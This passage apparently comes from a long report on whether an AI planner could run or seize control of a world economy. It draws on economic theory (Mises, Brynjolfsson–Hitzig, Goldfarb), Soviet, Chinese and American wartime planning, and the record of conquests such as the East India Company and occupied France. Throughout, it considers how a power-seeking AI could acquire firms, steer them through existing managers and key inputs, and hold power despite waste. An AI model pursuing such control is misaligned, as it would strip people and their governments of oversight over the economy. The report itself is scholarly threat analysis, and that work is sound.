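Some of Mises's followers are trying to turn his argument into a theorem of logic. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) write his theory of human action as axioms about actors, actions, ends, things and times. They derive standard results such as diminishing marginal utility. They also use the proof language Lean to check that the axioms are consistent, by building an example that satisfies all of them, in which Robinson Crusoe fishes forever.

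Komendarczyk and colleagues only sketch their results about planning, as future research. One is that economic calculation is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given economy has a feasible allocation that meets a given target. They say that once they add production to the axioms, they can describe, for any computer program, an economy that imitates it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A program that answered every planning question could tell this, so it cannot exist.

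If Komendarczyk and colleagues complete this proof, it will limit planners very little. Like the worst-case hardness proofs, it concerns a method that must work for every economy the axioms allow, including economies built to imitate computers, whereas a planner has only one. That economy also has finite stocks, and over a fixed period with finitely many options a planner could in principle try every plan, although this would take far too long. They say that they do not mean to rule out an omniscient planner, and that their result complements the arguments of Mises and Hayek.

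The other sketched result is that their language cannot express which allocation is best for society unless it includes prices. Two people in exactly symmetrical positions are interchangeable, so no formula can favour one over the other. This is a limit on one sparse language, and a planner with a narrow goal of its own can state that goal without comparing the two people.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

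If AI makes local knowledge easier to collect, Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot weakens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out how this would affect the ownership of firms.

Their model starts with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each party can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her café can carry on alone if she falls out with headquarters, which increases her share and gives her more reason to make the effort.

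The best form of ownership depends on two quantities:

- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable an extra bit of effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value, measured for one café working with headquarters, that the manager could obtain alone. It lies between 0 and 1.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If she owns her café, that part is 1/6 for working with headquarters plus α/2 for being able to operate without headquarters. Headquarters' own incentive is at least as strong under central ownership as when she owns her café, so central ownership is sure to be better when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, that is, when λ > 1 + 3α.

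So far the model assumes that headquarters can use a café without the manager's knowledge. Suppose instead that the ovens are useless without what she knows, and that she can't pass it on. When headquarters deals with one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, so the coordination gain disappears. Central ownership takes away her fallback with no offsetting gain, so local ownership is always better. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument.

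AI reverses the result if it makes the knowledge transferable. A model might learn what the manager knows from sales data, recordings and transcripts, and headquarters could then own both the knowledge and the ovens. The condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters may still have too much to think about. In the general version there are N local businesses, and headquarters can process only K of them. Central ownership is then sure to be better if

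λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The table gives the coordination gain that this requires for 100 businesses.

| Businesses headquarters can process (K) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With α at 0.5, an AI that raised capacity from 10 businesses to all 100 would reduce the required gain from about 15.1, which is hard to imagine, to 1.5, which is plausible where businesses depend closely on one another. For large N the threshold is close to (1 + α) × N/K, so it depends on the share of businesses that headquarters can process and hardly at all on their number. A planner with 100 million firms would face about the same threshold as one with 100 if both could process the same share.

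The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better below the threshold. The threshold of 15.1 is high partly because headquarters gets no value from working with the manager of a business it owns but can't process. If headquarters could leave those businesses to run as before, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 6.1. A planner that directs a few firms and leaves the rest alone would therefore do better than the formula suggests.

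The model is less informative about a single owner for the whole world. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that λ is the same regardless of which businesses headquarters combines or how many, an assumption they call "quite strong". A dairy gains a lot from coordinating with its own farms but almost nothing from coordinating with a cement works in Peru, so λ might favour large firms without favouring one firm that owns everything.

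The model also assumes that the parties jointly choose the ownership arrangement that produces the most value. A planner that wanted power might accept a less efficient arrangement, but it would still have to acquire the firms, and the model does not cover how.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even with very capable AI. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a human to decide. AIs may also create more unforeseen events. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these local decisions to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves, but the decline may not be steady because local decisions have an advantage in turbulent times.

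### Goldfarb's reply

Knowledge can also move outward from headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this briefly, and Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, centres on it. In a franchise, the local routines are often already in a manual, while headquarters has the know-how that is hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers. If AI gives a café owner that know-how, she may not need the franchise.

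Goldfarb adds that AI may let one person do the work of a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects access to spread widely, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and he thinks competition between developers would stop any one of them from controlling it. He doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

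In the model, a café owner who can do more by herself has a higher α. This has a limited effect because α cannot exceed 1, so the required gain never rises above about 2 if headquarters can process all 100 businesses. Goldfarb's point about online platforms may matter more. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify handle payments and logistics for huge numbers of sellers who still make their own business decisions. If independent firms can get most of the benefits of coordination through such platforms, common ownership adds little, and λ may be close to 1.

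His reply gives good reasons to doubt that AI must concentrate ownership. It is less reassuring about an AI takeover, because it assumes that AI "remains under human control". If every independent café used the same AI to set prices, order supplies and hire staff, that AI could steer all of them, however many owners there were. Several competing AIs would be a better protection than many owners.

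### What unlimited computing would leave unsolved

*Max* is a thought experiment about an AI that has no computing limits and tries to run an economy. It argues that Max would still do badly if it told firms how much to produce, because their managers would know more than Max and have interests of their own. Setting prices might avoid this problem. It would be better still for Max to leave the markets in place and steer them by adding a tax or subsidy to each price, for example to make polluters pay for the harm they do.

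A planner's best answer to false reports is to rely on them less. A meter on the pasteuriser records how much milk went through it, whatever the manager says. But it can't show how much the plant could have processed, and managers who want easy targets understate that, as Soviet managers often did. The planner can compare similar plants and pay each manager according to how far his costs are below the average of the others. A manager then gains nothing by exaggerating his own costs, unless all the managers exaggerate together. The planner could also put copies of itself in charge of the plants, which would solve the problem if the copies shared its goals.

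Failing projects create a related problem. Suppose a plant has cost £60 million so far, needs another £40 million, and will be worth £50 million. The planner should finish it, although it would not have started the plant if it had known the full cost. Managers who expect this will understate costs at the start. Economists call this problem a soft budget constraint, and Ova argues that producers who expect a rescue also make less effort. A planner could release money in stages, and could close some projects that are worth finishing so that its threats to cut off funding stay credible. Whether an AI would do this better than governments have is an open question.

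Another objection, made by Ova, is that people don't know some of their own preferences until they have to choose with limited money, so no survey could find them. A planner could still learn these preferences by keeping shops open and seeing what people buy. Mises and Lange both assumed that a socialist state would let people choose consumer goods, and one owner of all the world's firms could do the same. A planner that cared little for consumers would need less of this information, though it would still have to know what pay and conditions would keep people at work.

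Ova also raises an objection specific to AI planners, which learn about the economy from records of what people bought and sold when they had to pay. If the planner closes the markets, it stops the process that produced its training data. Ova offers this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of revealing preferences without binding budgets would defeat it. Cosmos Institute adds that any data set already reflects human judgements about what was worth recording.

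The objection is convincing against a planner that abolishes buying and selling. Its data would gradually go out of date, much as Mises expected the memory of market prices to fade. However, much of the data a planner needs does not come from markets. The planner can measure how much coke goes into a tonne of steel, or find out by experiment. Shops that stayed open would still produce records of what people choose. The biggest loss would be the market prices of machines, materials and whole firms, because nobody would trade them any more.

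An owner can partly replace market prices with internal prices. Divisions of the same company could bid for steel and machine time from fixed budgets, and the bids would show where each was most useful. Mises's followers would object that such bids mean little, because the bidders are not risking their own money. The owner could close the divisions that lose money and let managers keep part of the profit. This would make the bids more informative, but it would also give managers money of their own and good reasons to hide things from the owner.

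## The record of planned and wartime economies

The Soviet state owned nearly all the country's industry from about 1930 until the late 1980s. It could dismiss managers who misled it, and under Stalin it imprisoned or shot many of them, but managers kept hiding information from it. Its archives are the best available evidence of what happens when one centre tries to direct a whole economy. The United States in the Second World War is a useful comparison because its government left most firms privately owned and mainly steered them.

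### Gosplan and its material balances

The Soviet government created Gosplan, its state planning commission, in 1921, and the first five-year plan began in 1928. Each annual plan started with control figures, provisional targets that planners sent down the hierarchy, as *Material Balances* explains. Ministries and enterprises reported the inputs they needed and usually argued for easier targets. Gosplan then tried to match the supply of each important product to the demand for it.

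The planners' main tool was the material balance, which listed one product's sources, such as production, imports and stocks, against its uses, such as other industries, consumers and exports. Suppose the mills can supply 100 million tonnes of steel and the ministries ask for 120 million. If the planners order more steel, the mills need more coke and electricity, so those balances have to change too, and each change can require others.

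Gosplan did thousands of these calculations by hand and had no time for the 20 rounds that Cottrell and Cockshott allow. Instead, according to Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning* (1982), planners gave the ministries less than they asked for, called the reduced amount "satisfied" demand, and made them adjust their output targets to fit. Kushnirsky had worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute and thought the balances helped, though he saw nothing new in the theory.

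The Soviet Union had far fewer material balances than products. P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union* gives a figure of 1,943 for 1973, covering items that made up 70% of industrial production. Kushnirsky reports more than 2,000 for 1981. That is roughly one for every 6,000 of Nove's 12 million products.

A single balance therefore had to cover many different products. Planners added up coal of every grade in tonnes, and Kushnirsky says they argued for years over how to measure rolled metal. A plan could balance on paper while the mills made the wrong kinds of steel. Factories then used whatever steel they could get, which raised costs and lowered quality.

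Gosplan never tried to compute anything like the full plan in Shalizi's calculation. It balanced broad groups of products and left the details to the ministries and factories.

### What Stalin decided himself

*Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005) surveys research in the Stalin-era archives, which opened after 1991. Gosplan was weaker than most Western economists had thought. In the early 1930s its most comprehensive balances covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. Gosplan refused to say which customer should get which product. Stalin had told planners in 1929 that he did not want "balances" and "limits" that restricted his freedom of action, and a purge removed those who argued for realistic targets.

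Stalin and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee of about ten people, held power. In the 1930s they consistently set three targets: the investment budget, grain collections and foreign exchange. Ministries received investment money in roubles, and nobody seemed to know how much real construction it paid for. In the terms used here, Stalin mostly steered the economy, but he also stepped in to direct small parts of it whenever he liked.

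Stalin stepped in far more often than he wanted to. The Politburo made between 2,300 and 3,500 recorded decisions a year, some on matters as small as vegetable prices and the location of monuments. One meeting in March 1932 had 171 agenda items. In 1934, Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings. He had tried to delegate, but his subordinates knew he could overrule and punish them, so they sent even trivial questions up to him. An AI planner could handle 3,500 decisions in minutes, but its managers would have the same reason to pass decisions upward if it punished them for mistakes.

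In the ministry archives, researchers have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. All the others were drafts that almost any superior could change. The aviation minister complained in 1946, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times." Enterprises often received a few output targets halfway through the plan period, and officials worked out the cost and productivity targets afterwards for the record.

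Officials who distributed materials relied on guesswork and past practice. One said that his office gave 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then reversed the amounts in the next quarter to see what happened. Political connections also mattered. Researchers who studied how a Politburo commission distributed lorries and cars from a reserve in 1932 and 1933 found that a request's economic merits did not help predict whether it succeeded, but having a powerful patron did.

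Soviet factories kept running partly because managers broke the rules. They traded with one another without permission, sometimes by barter, to get parts that were due under the plan but had not arrived. Stalin's government distrusted these deals but depended on them. Perfectly obedient managers, such as copies of an AI planner, would not have made up for the planner's mistakes in this way unless it had told them to use their own judgement.

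### Padding, hoarding and rescue

Soviet enterprises routinely asked for more than they needed. A minister of heavy industry once asked how his enterprises had met their production plans in full with only 50% of the supplies they requested. An official who looked into it found that output had reached 102% of plan with 40% of the requested supplies, and that the figures for the year before were almost the same. In 1933, a factory that had just begun making vehicles on a new assembly line demanded the whole year's output for its own use.

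Gosplan knew that the requests were padded and cut them, which gave honest enterprises a reason to pad theirs too. Enterprises also hoarded materials because they could not rely on the next delivery.

Other tricks exploited the way the state measured output. Factories made too many products for planners to set a physical target for each, so most targets were in roubles. A factory could meet its target with less work by charging more, and this was easy with a new product that had no established price. The managers of one aircraft factory received a reprimand for poor work in 1934 and, a few days later, a reward for fulfilling the plan in roubles.

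Success also led to harder targets. Planners usually took the previous year's result and added a little, which Russians called planning "from the achieved level". Suppose a plant with a target of 100 tonnes could make 120. If it makes 102, the manager earns a bonus and next year's target may be 105. If it makes 120, next year's target may be 123, which the plant can't reach. The manager does better to make 102 and hide the spare capacity. Harrison thinks this routine contributed to the growing Soviet lag behind the West in the 1970s and 1980s. The routine also perpetuated early mistakes, because a factory that had started with too many lorries kept getting them.

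Enterprises that lost money seldom had to close, a condition the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. He argued that it gave firms an almost unlimited demand for materials and so caused chronic shortages. Gregory and Harrison find support for him in the archives. State trusts were already moving money from profitable to loss-making factories in the mid-1920s, and the government soon abandoned its attempts to stop this. When enterprises failed to pay one another, the state bank eventually covered the debts. Defence officials kept paying for research projects that they would have refused at the start if they had known the full cost.

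Giving firms more freedom is unlikely to work if soft budgets let them spend without limit, as one Soviet reform illustrates. At the end of 1932 the minister of heavy industry, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the steel, coal and oil industries, and told buyers and sellers to make their own contracts. Buyers had little reason to save money and tried to place hugely inflated orders. Sellers had no instructions on how to ration their output and faced prosecution if they refused an order. Within months the Politburo had the most radical reformers dismissed.

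Harsher punishment did not produce better information either. Between 1940 and mid-1955, Soviet courts passed 35.8 million criminal sentences in a country with about 100 million adults. Many were for lateness, absence or petty theft at work. But officials couldn't tell whether people who came to work were making an effort, and managers and workers covered for one another. In eight industries in 1947, almost a third of a million workers left their jobs illegally, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000.

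Stalin punished ministers for poor results, so he did not trust their figures. His best remedy was to make Gosplan responsible for reporting truthfully on the economy but not for its success. An AI planner could separate these roles by using independent auditors and sensors, at much lower cost.

### China's false harvests

The worst case of misreporting in a planned economy came during China's Great Leap Forward. In 1958 the Communist Party merged farms into huge communes and promised extraordinary harvests. Local officials competed to report record yields, and those who reported ordinary ones risked being denounced as rightists. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost twice that of 1957, but the later official figure was 200 million.

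The leadership acted on the false figures. It moved farm workers into steelmaking and construction, and the area sown with grain fell by about 9% in 1959. That year's harvest was only 170 million tonnes, but the state took about 67 million, up from 48 million in 1957, and exported about 4 million. When villages failed to deliver their quotas, officials accused the peasants of hiding grain and searched their homes. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in July 1959, and Mao Zedong dismissed him, which made honest reports even more dangerous. Most estimates of the deaths from 1959 to 1961 range from 15 to 45 million.

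False reports were only part of the cause of China's famine. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that more people died in the regions that produced more food per head. They blame a procurement system that could not respond to new information.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose each person needs 200 kg of grain a year. The state expects a harvest of 400 kg per person in a rich county and 250 kg in a poor one, so it sets quotas of 200 kg and 50 kg per person. Both harvests are then 20% smaller than expected, at 320 kg and 200 kg. If the state still collects its quotas, the rich county has 120 kg per person left and the poor one has 150 kg. People starve in both counties, and the rich one suffers more, although the two together grew more than enough grain.

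The arithmetic here is trivial, so faster computers would not have helped. Satellite images might have, because they can now give a fair estimate of a harvest without any official's report. But the leadership would have had to want accurate estimates, and it was punishing people who told it the truth.

### Growth and slowdown

Soviet output doubled between 1928 and 1937, and investment quadrupled, by the estimates Gregory and Harrison use. The government freed resources for this by holding down consumption, and 5.5 to 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Growth was fast again in the 1950s but slowed from the 1970s. The table compares the official Soviet figures with estimates by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and by Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who tried to remove hidden price rises from the official data.

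| Period | Official (% a year) | CIA (% a year) | Khanin (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The CIA measured gross national product, while the other two columns leave out most services, so the levels are not strictly comparable. All three show growth falling by roughly half or more. Over longer periods the estimates differ widely. According to official statistics, national income in 1985 was more than 80 times its 1928 level, while Khanin put it at about seven times. Part of this gap arose because factories met rouble targets by raising prices, which inflated the figures that the leadership used to judge its own plans.

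The economic historian Angus Maddison put Soviet output per head at about 21% of the American level in 1928, 36% in 1973 and 31% in 1989. A system that could not plan at all would hardly have narrowed the gap that much by 1973. Gregory and Harrison point out that the Soviet system also survived the German invasion and built modern nuclear and aerospace industries. It was much better at concentrating resources on a few priorities than at improving everything else.

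### The American war economy

When the United States began rearming, officials gave each military contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders. The ratings quickly lost their meaning, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) describe in *The Paradox of Planning*. An official who gave every contract the top rating could not be blamed for a delay, and contractors passed high ratings on to their own suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

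A rating also doesn't determine how much each customer should get. If a mill has 100 tonnes of copper and its top-rated orders total 150, it still has to choose among them. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history, explains that component manufacturers in this position had to fill orders by date. The Navy could therefore get electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent.

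The underlying problem was that the armed services had ordered more than the country could make. In January 1942 their programmes for the year came to about $60 billion, but the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge, thought industry could produce at most $40 billion. That summer and autumn, scores of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while others needed it for escort vessels. The Board had to persuade the services to cut their programmes before any system of control could work.

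The War Production Board also tried to allocate materials directly to each plant. In October 1942 this scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, became compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger contractors. Each contractor had to report its orders and stocks to the Board, which then decided what the contractor could buy. The Board did not have enough trained staff to do this well, and within weeks it announced a replacement for the plan.

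The replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The Army, the Navy and the other agencies that ordered goods told the Board how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment, which the agency divided among its main contractors. The contractors passed shares on to their subcontractors along with the orders. Mills supplied metal only against a valid allotment number. In the words of *Full Tide of War*, the Board used these few materials "as a rudder", and expected nearly everything else to adjust accordingly.

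This was steering in almost the same sense used here. An agency that received less steel had to build fewer tanks or ships, so it also needed less rubber, glass and labour, without anyone in Washington planning those. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The Board expected a supply of 15.4 million and allotted 16.7 million.

The plan could not ensure that the right ships got the scarce valves and motors, so the Board had to schedule the production of many components separately. The office that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers also overstated its needs and for a time kept what amounted to two sets of books. We should therefore expect exaggerated requests wherever people can get scarce materials by asking, not just under socialism.

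American munitions output, measured at constant 1943 costs, rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944. *Acquisition in World War II* counts nearly 88,000 tanks and more than 231,000 aircraft over the war years. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) puts American output of combat munitions in 1944 at more than one and a half times that of the Axis countries.

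Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to explain this success, although many historians have credited it. Munitions production had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked the month before, and many allotments went unused, which suggests that the metals were no longer very scarce. They find no clear effect of the plan on output growth in their statistical tests, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. They compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which firms and workers hurried to wherever the government was paying well.

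The American record shows that a government could steer a very large economy towards one goal by controlling a few key inputs while output stayed close to its peak, but it does not show that central planning won the war. The conditions were also favourable. Private firms still hired their own workers, chose their methods and kept part of the profit. Prices still existed, though the government controlled many of them. Nearly everybody agreed on the goal, which lasted only a few years.

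### Glushkov's network and Cybersyn

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted to replace Gosplan's hand calculations with a national computer network. The design he worked on from the early 1960s, OGAS, had a main centre in Moscow, between 100 and 200 regional centres, and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. He expected the network to take about 15 years to build and cost at least 20 billion roubles.

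The Soviet Union never built the proposed national computer network. The finance ministry and the statistical administration opposed the project, and in 1970 the Politburo approved a much weaker version without the network. Ministries had little reason to want a network that would let outsiders check their figures, and they built their own computer systems instead, many of them incompatible with one another.

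Gosplan had its own computer system, with more than fifty subsystems. Kushnirsky says its designers had promised to replace most planning calculations with mathematical optimisation, but about 90% of the work for annual plans turned out to be simple data processing. The designers set no final deadline and kept rewriting the project documents as long as they had funding.

An experiment with input-output tables in 1972 and 1973 ran into a more basic difficulty. Gosplan asked every ministry how much of each input it used per unit of output. The ministries' institutes divided the inputs each ministry had requested by its planned output, so they had to redo the calculation whenever Gosplan changed the targets. Any padding in the requests would also have entered the tables, and even a perfect calculation would then have overstated the inputs needed.

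Chile's Cybersyn was smaller, and parts of it did work. The British management consultant Stafford Beer began designing it in 1971 for Salvador Allende's socialist government, which was nationalising hundreds of firms. Factories sent figures on output, materials and absences by telex to a computer in Santiago, where a program checked them for unusual changes. The design gave a factory time to fix a problem itself before the system alerted anyone higher up. Beer meant the system to guide factories more than command them, because he wanted managers to keep their independence.

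According to the historian Eden Medina, about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which earned half the sector's revenue, had some connection to the system by May 1973. The team also built a prototype control room with seven chairs and screens on the walls, but nobody ran the economy from it. A simulator of the Chilean economy remained experimental. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

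Cybersyn's real test came in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telex machines to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to send the remaining lorries where they were most needed. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. It probably helped the government to hold out, though the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The statistical program and the simulator contributed little. Cybersyn's benefit was to bring news faster to the people who made the decisions.

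### What better computers would have changed

Some Soviet failures were failures of calculation. Gosplan could handle only a few thousand balances, made too few rounds of corrections, and lumped together products that were poor substitutes for one another. A laptop can now solve 2,000 simultaneous equations in about a second. Modern computers can balance much larger plans, which would have prevented many shortages. The Soviet record is therefore weak evidence that planning is computationally impossible, since Soviet planners never had the means to try it properly.

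Better computers would not have stopped padding, hoarding and false harvest reports, because the people who had the facts gained by misstating them. Soft budgets were a different problem, since officials often knew that a project was losing money and chose to keep it going. An AI planner would have to solve these problems with better measurement, better incentives or managers who shared its goals. The historical record offers little evidence of how well that would work, because no government has had such managers.

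Politics makes it hard to say how much of the damage came from planning itself. Stalin purged planners who wanted realistic targets, and Mao purged a minister who questioned the harvest figures. East and West Germany come closest to a controlled experiment. In 1990 East German output per worker was roughly a third of the western level, which is strong evidence that the planned economy did worse. But East Germany had paid far heavier reparations and lost millions of people to the West, so planning can't account for the whole gap.

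A planner that wanted power might not mind such a gap, because an economy can be wasteful, and even deadly, without the people who run it losing power. The Soviet leadership controlled its economy for about six decades, and the Soviet and Chinese governments both survived the famines they caused.

The Soviet Union could copy other countries, an advantage that a single owner of all the world's firms would lack. Gregory and Harrison find that Soviet leaders often decided where to put their research money by watching what other countries had achieved. A single owner would also have no foreign rival to fall behind, so it would be under less pressure to reform than the Soviet leaders were.

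## The record of conquests and mass takeovers of firms

The Soviet and American governments already ruled the economies they planned. An AI planner would first have to gain power over firms and officials who answer to somebody else. Conquerors and new owners have often gained such power with far fewer people than they would have needed to run what they took.

### The East India Company in Bengal

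The English East India Company was a London trading business with shareholders and a private army. In 1757 one of its commanders, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, who had around 50,000. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, replaced him three years later, and fought another war when his successor resisted. In 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor, Bengal's nominal overlord, granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, which had 20 to 30 million people. In return, the Company paid him 2.6 million rupees a year.

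According to the historian William Dalrymple, the Company then had 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers in Bengal. It could not have assessed millions of fields with so few clerks. Instead, an Indian official, Muhammad Reza Khan, went on collecting the taxes through landholders, who took them from the peasants and kept a share.

Clive expected a clear gain of about £1.65 million a year. Over the first six years the Company's net revenue in Bengal came to about £13 million, but soldiers, administration and buildings cost about £9 million. That left under £0.7 million a year, less than half of Clive's forecast. Many of the Company's employees made fortunes through private trade and "presents" from Indian rulers.

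A drought in 1769 led to a famine. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought that a third of the population had died, though many historians now consider that too high. He also reported that tax receipts were higher in 1771 than in 1768. The state kept collecting while people starved, as it did in China in 1959.

The Company nearly went bankrupt anyway. Its shareholders had voted themselves higher dividends because they expected revenue from Bengal, and it had promised the British government £400,000 a year. By the summer of 1772 it had large bills to pay and warehouses full of unsold tea, and a banking panic had made it hard to borrow. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and reorganised its government in India. The Company had won control of a country much larger than Britain, but it couldn't stop Parliament from putting its political decisions under a board of ministers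 in 1784.

Hastings also tried to manage the taxes more directly. He dismissed Reza Khan and auctioned the right to collect each district's taxes for five years. Many bidders promised more than the land could yield and fell into arrears. The Company had trouble checking what each estate could pay, because the hereditary local record-keepers who knew had little reason to tell it. In 1793 it stopped trying to find out and permanently fixed the landholders' payments in Bengal.

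### Indirect rule

Indirect rule is historians' term for control that leaves local rulers in place and works through them, which is close to what this report means by steering. By 1900 Britain controlled more than 500 Indian princely states this way, with about two-fifths of India's land and somewhat under a quarter of its people. A British official at a prince's court handled the prince's foreign relations and could have him removed, but the prince's own staff ran the state.

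Even the Indian provinces that Britain ruled directly had only about 1,000 senior civil servants for more than 200 million people. Hundreds of thousands of Indian subordinates did most of the administrative work. In the late 1930s, Nigeria had fewer than 400 British administrators for about 20 million people.

Indirect rule works badly where there are no existing rulers to work through. Many communities in south-eastern Nigeria had no chiefs, so the British appointed some and gave them powers that no local custom supported. Many of these chiefs took bribes. In 1929 a rumour that the government would tax women set off protests by tens of thousands of women, who attacked the chiefs' courts. Troops and police killed about 50 of them, and the government then had to reform the system. A planner that took over firms would rarely have this problem, because almost any firm with employees already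 has a manager they are used to obeying.

### German-occupied western Europe

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, but it took an army of about three million men, at least 27,000 of whom died. Under the armistice, French officials had to carry out the occupier's orders. INHA's *Nazi players and Institutions in the Context of the Spoliations in France* describes how the German military administration put a command post beside each French prefecture in the occupied zone and almost every subprefecture. There were 79 larger posts and 152 smaller ones.

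Germany did much the same in Belgium and the Netherlands. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a comparative history of the persecution of the Jews, explains that Germany supervised native officials partly because it lacked the staff and money to administer the countries itself. Joods Monument's *Civil administration* reports that the Germans replaced only a few of the most senior officials in the Netherlands, along with more than 300 mayors, police commissioners and others in essential posts.

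Chemins de mémoire's *The services of German repression in Occupied France* reports that about 21,000 German officials and police kept order in March 1942, in a zone that covered three-fifths of the country. Their commanders often complained of being short of staff. EHRI counts about 7,400 German police in France and about 100,000 French police. These figures exclude the German army's fighting units, which could have put down a revolt. Germany had fewer of these troops in France after 1941, but about a million by 1944, because it expected an Allied landing.

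Germany could mostly buy what it wanted from French factories instead of telling them what to make. It charged the French government 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost, and used the money to buy French goods. It also set an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by at least half, so the goods were cheap. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) quotes a French finance official who said that the Germans bought everything properly but "paid with the money that they stole from us". The table shows the paper's figures.

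| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9 |

The true shares were somewhat lower, because official GDP leaves out the black market. Even so, the payments came to about 111% of France's 1939 output, after adjusting for inflation. In 1943 they made up two-thirds of French government spending.

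Germany left the French government, which had moved to the town of Vichy, to find the money. About a third came from taxes, and the rest from borrowing and creating money. Vichy froze wages, controlled prices, and pressed banks to buy its bonds. By 1944 wages had risen by about 60% and official prices by 150%, so a worker's pay bought over a third less than before the war. Vichy's ministers worked hard to raise the money because they wanted to protect the franc and thought direct German administration would be worse, so Germany got a competent tax service.

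The later version of the paper, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), treats its estimates of the cut in French consumption as lower bounds. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes the paper's conclusion that France's payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

For occupied Europe as a whole, Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, but Denmark only about a tenth. German control also had limits, and Dutch farmers, for example, hid about 20 to 25% of agricultural production from the authorities.

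Germany did worse when it intervened more directly. Fritz Sauckel, its head of labour recruitment, wanted French workers for German factories and pressed Vichy into introducing compulsory labour service in February 1943. The draft drove many young men into the resistance. It also reduced output in French factories working for Germany, so the munitions minister, Albert Speer, began exempting their workers. German agencies in France also competed over police powers and stolen art. When a German negotiator remarked that the Reich was an authoritarian state, the French politician Pierre Laval replied, "And how many authorities!" A single AI planner would probably have less trouble with rival agencies, though it might still misjudge the side effects of a draft.

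Conquerors who relied on local officials gave them some power to refuse. In July 1942, French police arrested almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region for deportation, using lists that French authorities had compiled. Church leaders protested, the United States put pressure on Vichy, and in early September Laval refused to continue the large-scale arrests. The Germans wanted to keep order and French war production, so they did not insist, and none of the thirty trains they had set aside for October ran. In the Netherlands, the head of the SS had taken personal command of the Dutch police, and church protests did not slow the deportations. About a quarter of the Jews in France were murdered, and up to three-quarters of those in the Netherlands. Command of the police was one of many causes of this difference.

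The occupation ended because Allied armies drove the Germans out. Resistance made it more expensive but did not come close to ending it.

### Whether conquest pays

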